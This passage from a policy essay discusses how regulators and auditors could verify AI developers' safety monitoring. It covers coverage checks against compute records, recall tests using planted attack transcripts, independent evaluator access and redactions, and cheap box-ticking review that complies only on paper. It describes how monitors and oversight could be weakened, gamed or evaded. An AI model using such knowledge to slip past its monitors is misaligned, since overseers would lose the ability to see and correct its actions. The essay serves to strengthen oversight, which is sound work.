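Sceptics can argue that companies will meet such rules with the cheapest review that complies. In the worked example, giving each of the 500,000 daily flags a five-minute review costs $833,000 a day. If the law requires only that a person review every flag, the company could allow ten seconds each and pay about $28,000, or 3% as much. It would have a human decision on file for every case, but few of those decisions would be useful.

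Rules about quality are harder to satisfy this way, but someone has to measure the quality. Even a duty to publish accuracy can reveal little. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but catches no violations, so its recall is zero. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, recommends that platforms break down recall and precision, as well as accuracy, by language. Following this advice would serve Checkstep's business, but outsiders would also need these figures.

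The reports required by the Digital Services Act also contain inconsistent data, according to Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and considers the Act's compulsory audits one of its most important innovations because they let someone else check the platforms' claims.

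Auditors could check an AI developer's coverage and recall in much the same way. To check coverage, they could compare the monitor's logs with the records the company uses to bill customers or allocate computing. Every exchange uses computing, so any exchange that appears in those records but not in the logs went unmonitored. This comparison would have exposed the fault that left Anthropic's contractor platforms without classifiers, as long as the computing records included those platforms.

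Auditors could check recall by planting attacks, the kind of test whose results GovAI wants companies to report. If reviewers acted correctly on 90% of 385 planted transcripts, the true rate would probably lie between 87% and 93%. Reviewers who spent ten seconds on each flag would do badly on this test, even though the company could show that a person had read every flag. Auditors would need to change the planted cases regularly so that the company couldn't train its monitors and staff to recognise them.

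This kind of audit is feasible because some of the access already exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. In October, the company began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

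Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. A recall figure would not help a competitor train a better model, so developers have less reason to keep it secret, although details of exact coverage gaps could help an attacker.

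The redactions also show how much an evaluator depends on the company's permission. A company under financial pressure could end a voluntary arrangement or narrow its scope. This would be much harder if the law required the audit and a regulator chose the auditor.

### Evidence from a budget squeeze

The leading AI developers recently improved their monitoring while their businesses were growing quickly. Whether outside pressure can protect oversight will become clearer when one of them has to cut costs. The most useful evidence would be coverage, recall and review time per flag, measured the same way before and after the cuts. If incidents have a lasting effect, the monitoring that Anthropic added in August 2026 should still cover the same share of agent work after two or three years without a serious incident, even though there will probably be far more of that work.

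Meta's shift from reviewers to language models could provide an earlier test of the law. Meta already has to publish its moderator numbers for EU languages. If it also published them for other languages, researchers could see whether it cut fewer reviewers where the Digital Services Act applies. If it cut 10% of its Polish and Greek reviewers but 40% of its Turkish and Ukrainian ones, the law would be a likely reason for the difference, unless the models were simply better at Turkish and Ukrainian. To check that, researchers would also need error rates for each language. Spanish and English would be poor choices for the comparison because reviewers of those languages also serve many users outside the EU.

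A developer could test how much its customers value a monitor by offering a randomly chosen group a 2% discount on an agent without one. This would be safe only for a monitor that protects the customer's own files. If most of the group refused the discount, the developer would have a commercial reason to keep that monitor when money was short. For monitors that protect other people, the developer could instead ask customers to pay 2% more and see how many agreed.
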